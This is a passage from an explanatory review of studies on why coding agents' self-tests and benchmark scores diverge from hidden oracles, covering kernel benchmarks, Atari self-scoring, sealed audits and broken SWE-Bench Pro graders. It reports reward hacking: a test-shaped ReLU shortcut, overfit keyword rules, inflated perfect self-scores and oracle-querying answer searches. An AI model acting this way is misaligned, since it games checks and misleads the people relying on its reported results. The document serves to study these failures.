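| Original program | 1.0 s | 20.9 s |
| New program | 0.5 s | 20.4 s |
| Speedup | 2.0 | 1.02 |

The agent reports a twofold speedup and the oracle measures 2%, although the output is correct on both inputs and both timings are accurate. The oracle's figure is the relevant one for a user with 20 million rows, but a user who starts the program a thousand times a day on small files does get the twofold speedup. Which input is representative depends on how people use the program.

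A speedup also depends on the program it is measured against. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write kernels for KernelBench's 250 problems. The benchmark's standard baseline leaves TF32 off, a PyTorch setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia chips with little loss of accuracy. Users can turn it on with one line of code, and any kernel that uses the same hardware feature looks fast compared with a baseline that doesn't.

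The standard test has a weakness too, because its inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, and its reported speedup was 374x.

Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline and also tested each kernel on the original inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. GPT-5.5 had the best results, but the average speedup of its correct kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. (The average is a geometric mean, the usual choice for ratios.) They also applied the two changes one at a time, which shows how much each contributed:

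| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Original protocol | After the first change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (more test inputs) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 |

For chains of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, nearly all the apparent gain came from the weak baseline. Invalid kernels mattered more for single operations, where shortcuts like the one for ReLU are easiest.

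Like the 1.43, the 0.88 depends on the test setup. GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations averaged 1.63 in a lower-precision format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. The experiment does not measure how well agents time their own code, because the models wrote each kernel in a single response without running it, and the score is for the fastest correct kernel of five.

Timings also vary when the program hasn't changed. Ye and colleagues cite a test from PIE, an earlier study of program optimisation, that compared 500 pairs of identical programs. The average apparent speedup was 1.12, and in the top 5% it reached 1.91. A 10% gain in a single timing is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, and an agent that keeps the fastest of many versions will tend to favour those that ran fast by chance.

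### The two tests in Accelerate Bench

*Accelerate Bench* has 32 tasks, most of them based on scientific applications, and gives the agent eight hours for each. The agent works with a supplied public test rather than a verifier it wrote itself, and a private verifier times the final program on other inputs. The public test also reports whether the output is correct, but the agent cannot see the checking code.

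In one task, the program SU2 simulates airflow around a wing, and the private inputs use different air speeds and wing angles. When the private inputs are larger, a saving like the start-up time in the invented example matters less.

The verifier checks the whole workflow. For example, some tasks require a program to save its state and resume from the saved file in a new process. The benchmark's developers tried the verifier on 14 prepared variants of two programs, and it accepted all six valid ones and rejected all eight invalid ones. Four variants that had passed tests of a single component failed when the verifier ran the complete application.

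Sixteen agents attempted each task once, and 472 of the 512 results were correct. Of those, 346 were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Three of the 40 failures were Claude Opus 5.5 runs that the provider's safety system stopped. The main results do not compare the private test's verdicts and timings with those from the agent's last public test, so they give no disagreement rate or score gap. Some programs that failed the private test may also have failed the public one.

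The developers measured how much a speedup depends on the conditions of the test. The verifier measured speedups between 0.92 and 1.02 for unmodified programs, so timing noise was small. Settings had a much larger effect. One agent changed only the build and runtime settings of GROMACS, which simulates molecules. With AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once, the program ran at 2.12 times its original speed on four threads but only 0.71 times on one.

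In another run, on the fluid simulator Palabos, the program took 1.5 seconds with four threads and 11 minutes with the default number, because the default was based on all 192 processors of the host machine. An agent that times its program with one thread count and submits it with another can report a real speedup even though the program it submits runs slower.

### AgentSWE: large gains on the visible cases

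In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build and improve other agents. Ten of the 25 tasks call for a new agent, ten for new features in an existing one, and five for a higher score on a benchmark. The coding agent receives a written requirement and some development cases. It can submit its work at any time and get a score and feedback on those cases, so the development score comes from supplied tests, as in *Accelerate Bench*. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on held-out cases.

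The gap between development and held-out scores was widest on the tasks that required building a new agent. Five models made 50 attempts, and 11 of these attempts ended with a development score of at least 90 out of 100. The agents from those 11 attempts averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

Part of this fall comes from the design of the tasks. Each task has two development cases, which demonstrate only a small part of the requirement, and six held-out cases, which also test things the requirement states but the development cases leave out. An agent can therefore score well on the development cases without hard-coding them and still lack most of what the customer asked for. One of the 11 did hard-code its two cases. The average held-out score over all 50 attempts was 11.2, so in this small sample a development score of 90 did not indicate a better agent.

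The five optimisation tasks give a cleaner comparison because the development and held-out cases come from the same pool and the same grader scores both. The coding agent starts with a working agent for a benchmark such as TerminalBench and tries to raise its score. The versions with the best development scores gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. On the held-out cases, 13 of the 25 final versions beat the starting agent, nine did worse and three matched it.

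For the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added rules that used keywords in a task to select instructions written for the categories it had seen. The agent gained 59.4 points on the development cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. Both measurements can be right, but only the held-out result estimates how the agent will do on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether self-written cases help. On two of the tasks that call for a new agent, they told the coding agent to write additional cases and run its work from start to finish. The average held-out score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on the other. With three attempts per condition, neither rise exceeds the usual variation between attempts.

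### Replacing the tests with a proof

If the goal is speed alone, a proof can establish that the new program is valid. Ye and colleagues ask an agent for a faster version *f′* of a function *f* and a proof that *f*(*x*) = *f′*(*x*) for every input *x*. The agent writes both in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving facts about them. Lean's proof checker then checks the proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent cannot alter the original function. The checker rejects proofs that rely on new assumptions and confirms that the code to be timed is the code in the proof.

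One function searches a list for a value that makes up more than half of it. The original counts every element and then looks for a large enough count. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the length of the list. The agent proved that both versions always agree by showing that the counts of two different values cannot add up to more than the length, so no second value can also pass half. The new version ran 3.74 times as fast.

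A proof of this kind needs no test inputs and no tolerance. It would rule out the ReLU shortcut, since returning the input unchanged is wrong for every negative number. But it guarantees only that the new program does what the old one did. A faster median function proved equivalent to the faulty one would still return 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

A proof of equality would not help with the delivery route either, because the aim is to find a different answer. The proof would have to show that every plan the program returns obeys the rules, which someone would first have to write down. If they left out the capacity limit, the plan with the overloaded van would still pass. Exact equality is also too strict for many numerical programs, because adding numbers in a faster order changes the rounding. Ye and colleagues suggest proving a bound on the error instead, but they have not yet tried it.

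In their experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a faster version with an accepted proof for 156 of 189 small functions. The average speedup over all 189 was 1.85x, but the median was only 1.12x. Thirty-eight functions became more than twice as fast, and the largest speedup, 128,292x, came from using a formula instead of a loop to add up numbers.

Ye and colleagues also translated programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and agents rewrote 92 functions in 17 of them. Every rewrite was faster than the function it replaced, with an average speedup of 1.86 times. When they timed the complete applications, 47 of 51 scenarios ran faster, but the average speedup was only 1.12 times because much of each program had not changed. For example, if a function takes 23% of a program's runtime and becomes 1.86 times as fast, the whole program becomes 1.12 times as fast.

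These numbers do not follow from the proofs, which cover what a program returns but not how long it takes. An algorithm that needs fewer steps on very long inputs can be slower on the inputs people use. Ye and colleagues therefore had to time every rewrite. They ran the old and new versions in nine pairs, alternated which went first, and used inputs that the agent had not seen.

The baseline matters here too, because the 1.12 is relative to each application's own Lean translation. The optimised Lean versions took nearly seven times as long as the original programs on average and were faster in only 3 of the 51 scenarios. Ye and colleagues tested the translations, and across 40 programs the Lean versions passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The proofs guarantee that optimisation did not change the Lean program's results, but not that the Lean program behaves like the original.

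## Why can the agent's own score stay high while the oracle's score falls?

An agent that tries many versions of a program and keeps the one that scores best on its own tests will usually overestimate that version, even if it doesn't try to cheat. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, and choosing the highest score favours both.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose the agent's own scores and the true quality of its versions each follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is *r*. Quality then splits into two parts:

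quality = *r* × own score + √(1 − *r*²) × *Z*

*Z* is the part of a version's quality that the agent's tests don't measure. It has a mean of zero and is independent of the agent's own scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) uses this split to work out the expected quality of the highest-scoring of *N* versions. The choice depends only on the scores, so *Z* still averages zero for the chosen version. Its expected quality is therefore *r* times its expected score, and its expected score is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

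| Versions tried | Expected own score of the chosen version | Expected quality, *r* = 0.5 | Expected quality, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

With one version there is no gap on average. At *r* = 0.5 the gap is 0.77 standard deviations after ten versions and 1.62 after 1,000. Better tests shrink it, but at *r* = 0.8 it still reaches 0.65 after 1,000 versions. (A common shortcut for the expected maximum, √(2 ln *N*), is accurate only for enormous *N*. For 1,000 versions it gives 3.72 instead of 3.24.)

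Small tests make this worse because luck affects their scores more. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own model overnight. The agent wrote many edits and kept one. On one night, its own small tests showed more completed tasks after an edit, but the nightly confirmation run on 256 reserved tasks did not show the same improvement. Without that run, the agent would have adopted the edit.

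The correlation *r* can be low even for capable models. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models from two leading families 86 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are easy to grade exactly. A model's eight attempts included a correct answer far more often than the model could identify it.

### From a growing gap to a falling score

In the table above, true quality rises more slowly than the agent's score, but it keeps rising, so an agent that tries more versions still ends up with a better one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same point about training language models against a learned score. If the score were just the true reward plus independent noise of this kind, the true reward would always rise with it. In the paper's experiments it did not always rise, so there must have been another cause.

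However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that the correlation between score and goal goes to zero among the most extreme scores, even in the benign case where optimising the score also improves the goal. In the normal model with *r* = 0.5, the correlation is about 0.19 among versions with an own score above 2. Small differences in score are therefore a poor guide to which version is better once an agent has reached the top of its own scale.

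True quality can fall if the search reaches programs for which the score no longer tracks it. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write short Python programs. The reward came from a scorer that rated programs on surface features of the code, without running it. They had fitted this scorer to the real test results of 1,600 programs that the model wrote before training. Over 400 training steps, the scorer's average rating rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The average result on the real tests also rose to 0.62 at first, but then fell to 0.06. By then the model was writing fragments of about 17 tokens, which the scorer overrated because it had been fitted to ordinary programs.

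In a second run, the scorer was refitted every 25 steps to the real results of a tenth of the latest programs. The final test result was 0.40, compared with 0.46 when the real tests were used as the reward. The experiment had one run per condition and used a deliberately crude scorer.

True quality does not always fall, either. In one of their simpler experiments, a weak scorer picked the best of *N* random programs, and true quality peaked when *N* was around 512 and was lower at 2,048. When they repeated this with a much larger set of possible programs, true quality levelled off instead, at 0.191 when *N* was 256 and 0.184 when it was 4,096.

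Another of their experiments is closer to an agent that judges its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote many solutions to each of 60 programming exercises and then graded them without running them. When it chose between two solutions, its choice scored 84% of what a perfect judge's choice would have scored on the tests. With 32 solutions, this fell to 73%. That ratio can fall even while the chosen programs improve, if the best available ones improve faster. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance.

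An agent that writes its own tests can also change them, which is a problem none of these experiments has. Suppose an agent's program passes nine of its ten tests. The agent then rewrites the program and replaces the failing test, and the new program passes all ten. The score has risen from 0.9 to 1.0, but the two scores come from different sets of tests, so the new program may be worse than the old one.

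### Ten rounds of Atari

The Atari study by Guo and colleagues is designed to allow the agent's own score to stay high while the oracle's score falls. Each run starts with a weak game-playing program and a first set of tests, and the agent spends ten rounds rewriting both. The agent's own score is the number its tests produce, from 0 to 1, which is usually the share of tests that pass.

The oracle is the final program's average game score over 30 complete games the agent never sees. These games also behave slightly differently from the ones the agent works with. For example, the game may sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the one the program chose.

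Seven models each tackled five games, with every new version replacing the old one. All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 programs earned fewer points than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game:

| Game | Random play | Human reference | GPT-5.5: points (self-score) | Gemini-3-Flash: points (self-score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | 7.9 (0.91) |
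| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 (1.00) | −16.2 (0.90) |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 (1.00) | 282 (0.86) |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 (1.00) | 71 (0.70) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 (1.00) | 1,572 (0.81) |

Gemini-3-Flash had the lower self-score but more points in all five games. (The paper elsewhere gives 779 for GPT-5.5 on Ms. Pac-Man, which doesn't change this.) Across all 35 results, the average self-score was 0.93 for the programs that did worse than random play and 0.92 for the rest.

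Six of the 15 results below random are scores of −21 in Pong, which means the program lost every point. Random play scores −20.7, so these six are barely worse than random. Outside Pong, 9 of 28 results were below random.

A test that checks whether the program returns a legal move can pass correctly while the program loses every game. The agent is wrong to take such a pass as a sign that the program plays well. A self-score of 1.00 isn't an estimate of points, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense.

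Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a bad program. In a *failure to discover*, the agent never finds a good way to play, and its tests give it no reason to keep looking. In a *failure to retain*, the agent finds one and later edits it away. One unprotected run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Breakout reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the agent had no sign that its game score had at one point fallen by more than half.

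The final score does not show whether an agent never found a good program or found one and failed to keep it. An agent that finishes Pong at −21 may have played better in an earlier round. Saving the best version so far would prevent the second failure if the agent could recognise which version was best, but it would not help an agent that had never found a good program.

The paper also claims that weaker models tend to overwrite good strategies while stronger ones are more stable, but the evidence is mixed. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5 lost on average 9.5 points from a peak of 17.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 5.8 from 18.0.

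### A sealed audit

The researchers added the hidden audit from the first section to stop agents from replacing a good program with a worse one. The agent sees only whether the audit accepted its proposal. If a proposed program's average points are lower than the current program's by more than a set margin, the audit rejects it and the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The audit uses different games from the 30 used for the final score.

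The margin keeps ordinary variation between games from blocking every change. If the margin were 10%, a program that scores 14 in the audit could be replaced by one that scores 12.6. The next round then compares against the new program, so small losses can add up. Ten accepted losses of 10% in a row would leave about 35% of the original score.

Guo and colleagues compared the audit with several other rules on Breakout, using six of the models and three runs per rule. Two of the rules are meant to improve the agent's own tests. One allows only edits that make the tests stricter, and the other requires the new program to beat a trivial opponent in the agent's own check. Each did worse than no rule for four of the six models. An agent can make its tests stricter on cases that don't matter, and a program that has become much worse may still beat a trivial opponent.

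A third rule, closer to the audit, keeps the old program and tests unless the new version does well enough on the agent's own tests. The last condition uses the same audit but also tells the agent the audit scores after a rejection.

| Breakout points, mean ± half the range | No gate | Gate on own tests | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
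| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

The sealed audit beat having no gate for every model. Revealing the scores lowered the average for five models and left it unchanged for DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that the agent can treat a number as a new target to optimise, which gives it much more to work with than a single yes or no. Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, and the largest (Doubao) comes from the model whose runs varied most. If revealing the scores made no difference, all five changes would still go in the same direction about one time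 in 16. Even with its scores revealed, the audit beat having no gate for five of the six models, so an audit that reveals its scores is still much better than none.

In three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Ms. Pac-Man from 204 to 1,092 points. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax finished at −21 with or without the audit, which can only choose between the programs an agent gives it.

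### How much of the gain comes from keeping the old version?

The audit both brings in outside evidence and lets the system keep the old program. An agent without a gate always moves on to its latest version, however good the previous one was. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues ran a pilot on Breakout in which every condition had the same number of proposals.

| Final points (average loss from the run's peak) | No gate | Gate on own tests | Sealed audit |
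|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (5.8) | 16.4 (0.0) | 16.2 (1.4) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (10.0) | 17.6 (0.1) | 20.8 (0.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (2.3) | 1.6 (1.4) | 2.5 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (9.5) | 19.9 (0.6) | 22.0 (0.0) |
| Average | 7.7 (6.9) | 13.9 (0.5) | 15.4 (0.4) |

The gate on the agent's own tests accounts for 6.2 of the 7.7 points gained. All three conditions reached similar peaks, so most of the difference comes from whether the agent kept what it had found. The hidden games added another 1.5 points on average, but nothing for DeepSeek.

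This result casts some doubt on the paper's conclusion that an outside signal is necessary. If the agents' own tests were worthless, a gate based on them should not have protected good programs. The tests may contain some information, or any gate may help if it rejects enough proposals, because an agent that changes its program less often has fewer chances to ruin it. The gate based on the agents' own tests rejected an average of four proposals per run, and the sealed audit rejected about seven. Testing a gate that rejects the same number of proposals at random would show which explanation is right.

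The pilot also conflicts with the larger experiment, where a gate on the agent's own tests beat having no gate for only two of the five models that finished. With this gate, GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 in the pilot but 7.2 in the larger experiment. The larger experiment did not give each condition the same number of proposals, which may explain part of the conflict, but with so few runs the size of the gate's benefit is uncertain.

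A longer run with DeepSeek shows a weakness in the audit itself. The audit accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 that followed. Those 19 had audit scores between 5.7 and 8.0, far below the current version's 14.2, so the rejections look right. But accepting the second version was a mistake. It scored better than the first in the audit (14.2 against 12.7) and worse in the final games (13.8 against 17.6). The audit used a limited number of games, so it too could favour a lucky program. The agent then stayed at 13.8, and the unprotected run finished not far behind at 12.2.

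### Was the final test fair?

The agents could not have known that the final games might repeat an action, because nobody told them and their tests ran on the version they could see. A program can play well in that version and badly in the final games, and its high self-score would still have been accurate for the version the agent tested. On this view, the study partly measures the difference between the two versions, which better self-testing could not have revealed.

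The objection also applies to the losses over time. When DeepSeek's program dropped from 17.6 to 7.5 points, both figures came from the hidden games. The new program may have been better at the ordinary game.

The changed rules probably don't explain everything. Occasionally repeating a random player's moves would hardly affect its score, and 15 of the programs scored below random play. A Breakout program that fails when the game occasionally repeats a move was probably not robust to begin with. Running every saved program in the ordinary game as well would show how much of the fall is due to the changed rules. Any remaining gap between the agent's score and the oracle's would be due to the agent's tests.

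The changed rules might also explain why the audit worked. If the audit games repeat actions in the same way as the final games, the audit gives the system information about the final games that the agent could not get. The audit would still be useful, since real use also differs from what an agent can test. But the benefit would come from knowing the conditions of use, and an agent that knew them could write better tests itself.

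Sometimes the agent's own update causes the gap between the two scores. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) gives the example of a car that changes lanes, which alters how the cars around it move. A replay of old traffic would not include their reactions, so an update can look better in every test beforehand and still be worse on the road. The paper's remedy is to run a few realistic trials on the cases where the result could change the decision to replace the old version.

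### A limit on any gate that uses only the agent's evidence

Guo and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what any gate can achieve if it relies only on what the agent can see. This evidence includes the code, the agent's tests and all their results. For some of the possible evidence the gate accepts a proposal, and for the rest it rejects it. As in the section on measurement, write *s* for the share of good proposals that it accepts and *f* for the share of bad ones, which here means those that make things worse. Then

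false rejection rate + false acceptance rate = (1 − *s*) + *f* = 1 − (*s* − *f*)

A gate can only make *s* much larger than *f* if good and bad proposals tend to produce different evidence. The *total variation distance*, TV, measures how different the evidence is. It is the largest difference in probability that any event in the evidence can have between the two kinds of proposal, and it runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always distinguishable). "The gate accepts" is one such event, so *s* − *f* cannot exceed TV. Therefore

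false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

For example, suppose an agent's tests all pass for 95% of its good proposals and 75% of its bad ones, and the gate has no other evidence. TV is then 0.2, so under any rule the false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to at least 80%, and at least one of them is 40% or more. A gate that accepts whenever the tests pass has a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 75%. A stricter gate can accept fewer bad proposals only by rejecting more good ones.

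In FeatureArc, *s* − *f* for the last test result was about 0.04. This is only a lower bound on TV, because the full record of an attempt might contain better evidence than whether the last test passed.

The same limit applies to a person who decides based on the agent's report. The limit doesn't determine how large TV is, and nobody has measured TV for the Atari agents. It also doesn't prove that agents need an outside audit, because an agent can raise TV by gathering better evidence, for instance by playing more games with each version. Repeating a test that always gives the same result would not help, nor would adding tests that share the code's misreading of the task. Like any other evidence, an outside audit is useful because its results differ between good and bad proposals.

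### Putting pressure on a score

A score may hold up in use because no person or program has tried to raise it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests this with an agent that designs machine-learning models. The agent chooses the dataset columns, model type and training settings, and gives reasons for its choices.

Their *Rationale Consistency Score* checks these reasons. If the agent claims that a column is important, the system removes the column, retrains the model and records how far accuracy falls. The score is the average fall over all the agent's claims, with any increase in accuracy counted as zero. The researchers, rather than the agent, wrote this verifier, so the study is about what happens when an agent's work is optimised for a given score, not how well agents write tests.

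An agent can easily inflate an average like this. Suppose it makes eight claims, and accuracy falls by 0.02 for four of them and not at all for the others. The score is 0.01. If the agent drops the four claims that showed no fall, the score doubles to 0.02, although the model it designed hasn't changed.

Before looking for such behaviour, Lee and colleagues measured how much the score influenced the search. Their *pressure ratio* divides the average amount that the score adds to the agent's objective by the standard deviation of accuracy among the designs in that run. In their existing set-up, the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six datasets, so the score had too little influence for an absence of gaming to mean much.

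They then increased the weight of the score until the ratio reached 64 on one dataset, but the agent still did not shorten its lists of claims. When they explained the averaging rule in a prompt and told the agent to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. So the agent could game the score this way, but the search never led it to do so.

This null result is weak evidence that the score is robust. The agent's feedback did not include the number of claims, and the agent had fewer than 40 rounds per run to discover the connection by chance. The working version of the score also tests several claims about columns together, so dropping an empty claim may not raise it. Lee and colleagues call the null result "largely structural".

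A badly weighted score can lead an agent to choose a less accurate design even if the agent hasn't discovered a trick for raising the score. At the highest weight, 13 of 18 runs would have selected a different design based on accuracy alone, and the chosen design was up to 0.19 less accurate on the validation data.

In a separate experiment, the agent could check up to four claims per round before committing to them. On four datasets it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, as you would expect if it was just dropping the ones that failed. But running the same set-up twice changed the number of claims by up to 11%, and only one of the four decreases was larger than that.

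On Credit-G, a credit-scoring dataset, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50% with access to the check, while the score on fresh data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The scoring rules alone could have produced this drop. For designs with ten columns or fewer, they cap the recorded fall in accuracy at 0.02 per claim. All three final designs with access had eight columns, so they could not have scored above 0.02 however good their reasons were. All the designs without access had at least 11 columns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may explain part of the drop. The score also fell on an online-shopping dataset where the cap did not apply, from 0.069 to 0.024, but the runs varied too much to be sure of a real difference.

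Another result deserves some doubt. On the same shopping data, accuracy was 0.79 without the score and 0.68 with it included at its normal low weight. The paper presents this as its most direct evidence that a verifier can backfire. But the pressure ratio was 0.007, the lowest of all, and a term that small seems unlikely to have caused such a large drop. There were also only three runs in each condition.

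The study used only one model, Solar Pro 3, and one verifier. Its most useful contribution is checking whether the score had any influence before asking whether the agent games it, since the second question makes little sense until the first is answered.

### Agents that can query the oracle

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images. Each task has a published specialist model that the agent can find and run. In one part of the study, agents could also check their true score whenever they liked, using a tool that compared their current answers with the correct ones. Two models, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, made 4,800 attempts with this tool.

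Depending on the model and the task, agents requested a score no more than twice in 60% to 85% of runs, and in many runs they never requested one. To find agents that were using the scores to search for the answers, Wiedmann and colleagues flagged runs with at least five requests in which at least half of the repeat requests followed only file edits, with no code run since the previous request. They flagged 210 runs (4.4%), mostly on the redshift task, where one agent requested 111 scores while adjusting the last step of its calculation. That task has only 20 galaxies, so 111 scores reveal a lot about the right answers.

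The 4.4% figure depends on the rule, which does not flag an agent that reruns a script with slightly different settings before each call to the oracle, even though that agent is also searching with the oracle's help. Between 8% and 22% of runs made five or more calls.

Access to the tool raised the scores. On the three tasks where the specialist outperforms the language model alone, the study measures the fraction of the gap between them that an agent closes, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means matching the specialist.

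| | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, flagged runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 0.865 | 0.889 | 0.878 |

Leaving out the flagged runs barely changes the results for Qwen, but it shrinks Step's gain from 0.024 to 0.013, so nearly half of that gain came from the flagged runs. Wiedmann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leaving them out barely changes the results.

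Agents with the tool were also much better at predicting their own scores. Qwen's average overestimate, on the same scale, fell from 0.093 without the tool to 0.002 with it. An agent can repeat the score it read from the tool, so this doesn't show that the agents became better judges of their work. Without the tool, about three quarters of runs checked only whether the answer had the right format, and asking the agents to verify their work more carefully hardly changed that.

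In the fourth task, 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy, knowing the true score helped little. The specialist model for this task is worse than the language model itself, so the best approach is to ignore it. In the study's baseline, Qwen answers about 97% of the questions correctly on its own, but as an agent it averaged 71% because it relied on the specialist. With the tool it reached 73%. The agent was given its mediocre score but still did not switch to answering the questions itself, much like the agents that stayed at −21 in Pong under the sealed audit.

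The tool used the same correct answers as the final grade, so an agent could have raised its grade by adapting to the tool. In the Atari study, by contrast, a program that had adapted to the audit still had to play 30 other games. Measuring how much of the improvement is real would require a second set of galaxies and sequences that the tool never scored.

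## When the two disagree, can the oracle be the one that is wrong?

Making a grader read-only stops the agent from changing the expected answers, but those answers may have been wrong from the start. If they were, a study that uses the grader as its oracle will record false acceptances and false rejections where the agent's own tests were right.

### How a locked grader goes wrong

Some graders require behaviour that the task doesn't state, or even the opposite of what it states. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and later corrected it. The benchmark SWE-Bench Pro uses their tests from before the correction. One test passes only if the operator returns `false` when checking that 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159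 and 4, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

A grader can also reject a valid alternative solution. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, in which the agent arranges a meeting by email and calendar. If the result differs slightly in formatting or timing, the grader gives it zero, the same score as for doing nothing.

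Other graders pass faulty work. One SWE-Bench Pro task for the forum software NodeBB requires registration to work with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Shi and colleagues tested for this weakness. They had coding models write 603 graders for office documents, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. They then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 graders failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but averaged it with so many other items that the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. So a grader that accepts the reference answer has not been shown to detect errors.

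The grading can also fail for technical reasons. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, noticed that simple commands in Claude Code were adding tens of minutes to some runs. Claude Code was sending each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. Their set-up did not forward those requests, so each one timed out after about 120 seconds, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway. Under a time limit, such delays look like failures of the agent.

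### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI developed, takes its tasks from the histories of real software projects and grades them with hidden tests. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
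2. Agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the repository and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. In parallel, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

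OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews' percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, but the reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Any broken tasks among the 445 that it let through are missing from both counts. As shares of the flagged tasks, the two results are 70% and 87%.

OpenAI also gives an agreement figure of 74%, which it describes as how often the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories of fault that the agent-assisted review had assigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* instead reports it as the share of cases on which the two reviews agreed. The totals give only a range for agreement on whether a task is broken at all. At least 163 tasks must be in both counts (200 + 249 − 286) and at most 200 can be, so the two reviews reached the same verdict on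 between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks.

The problems fall into four categories. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention. (In FeatureArc, by contrast, the agents' code failed to compile because names were missing, but the agents had been given most of those names.) Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass, and misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. The reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

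One broken task, from the Open Library project, asks for a function that writes an entry in a table of contents as text. The prompt specifies the output down to single characters. With ␣ for a space, the two versions are:

```
Prompt:       "␣| Chapter 1 | 1"
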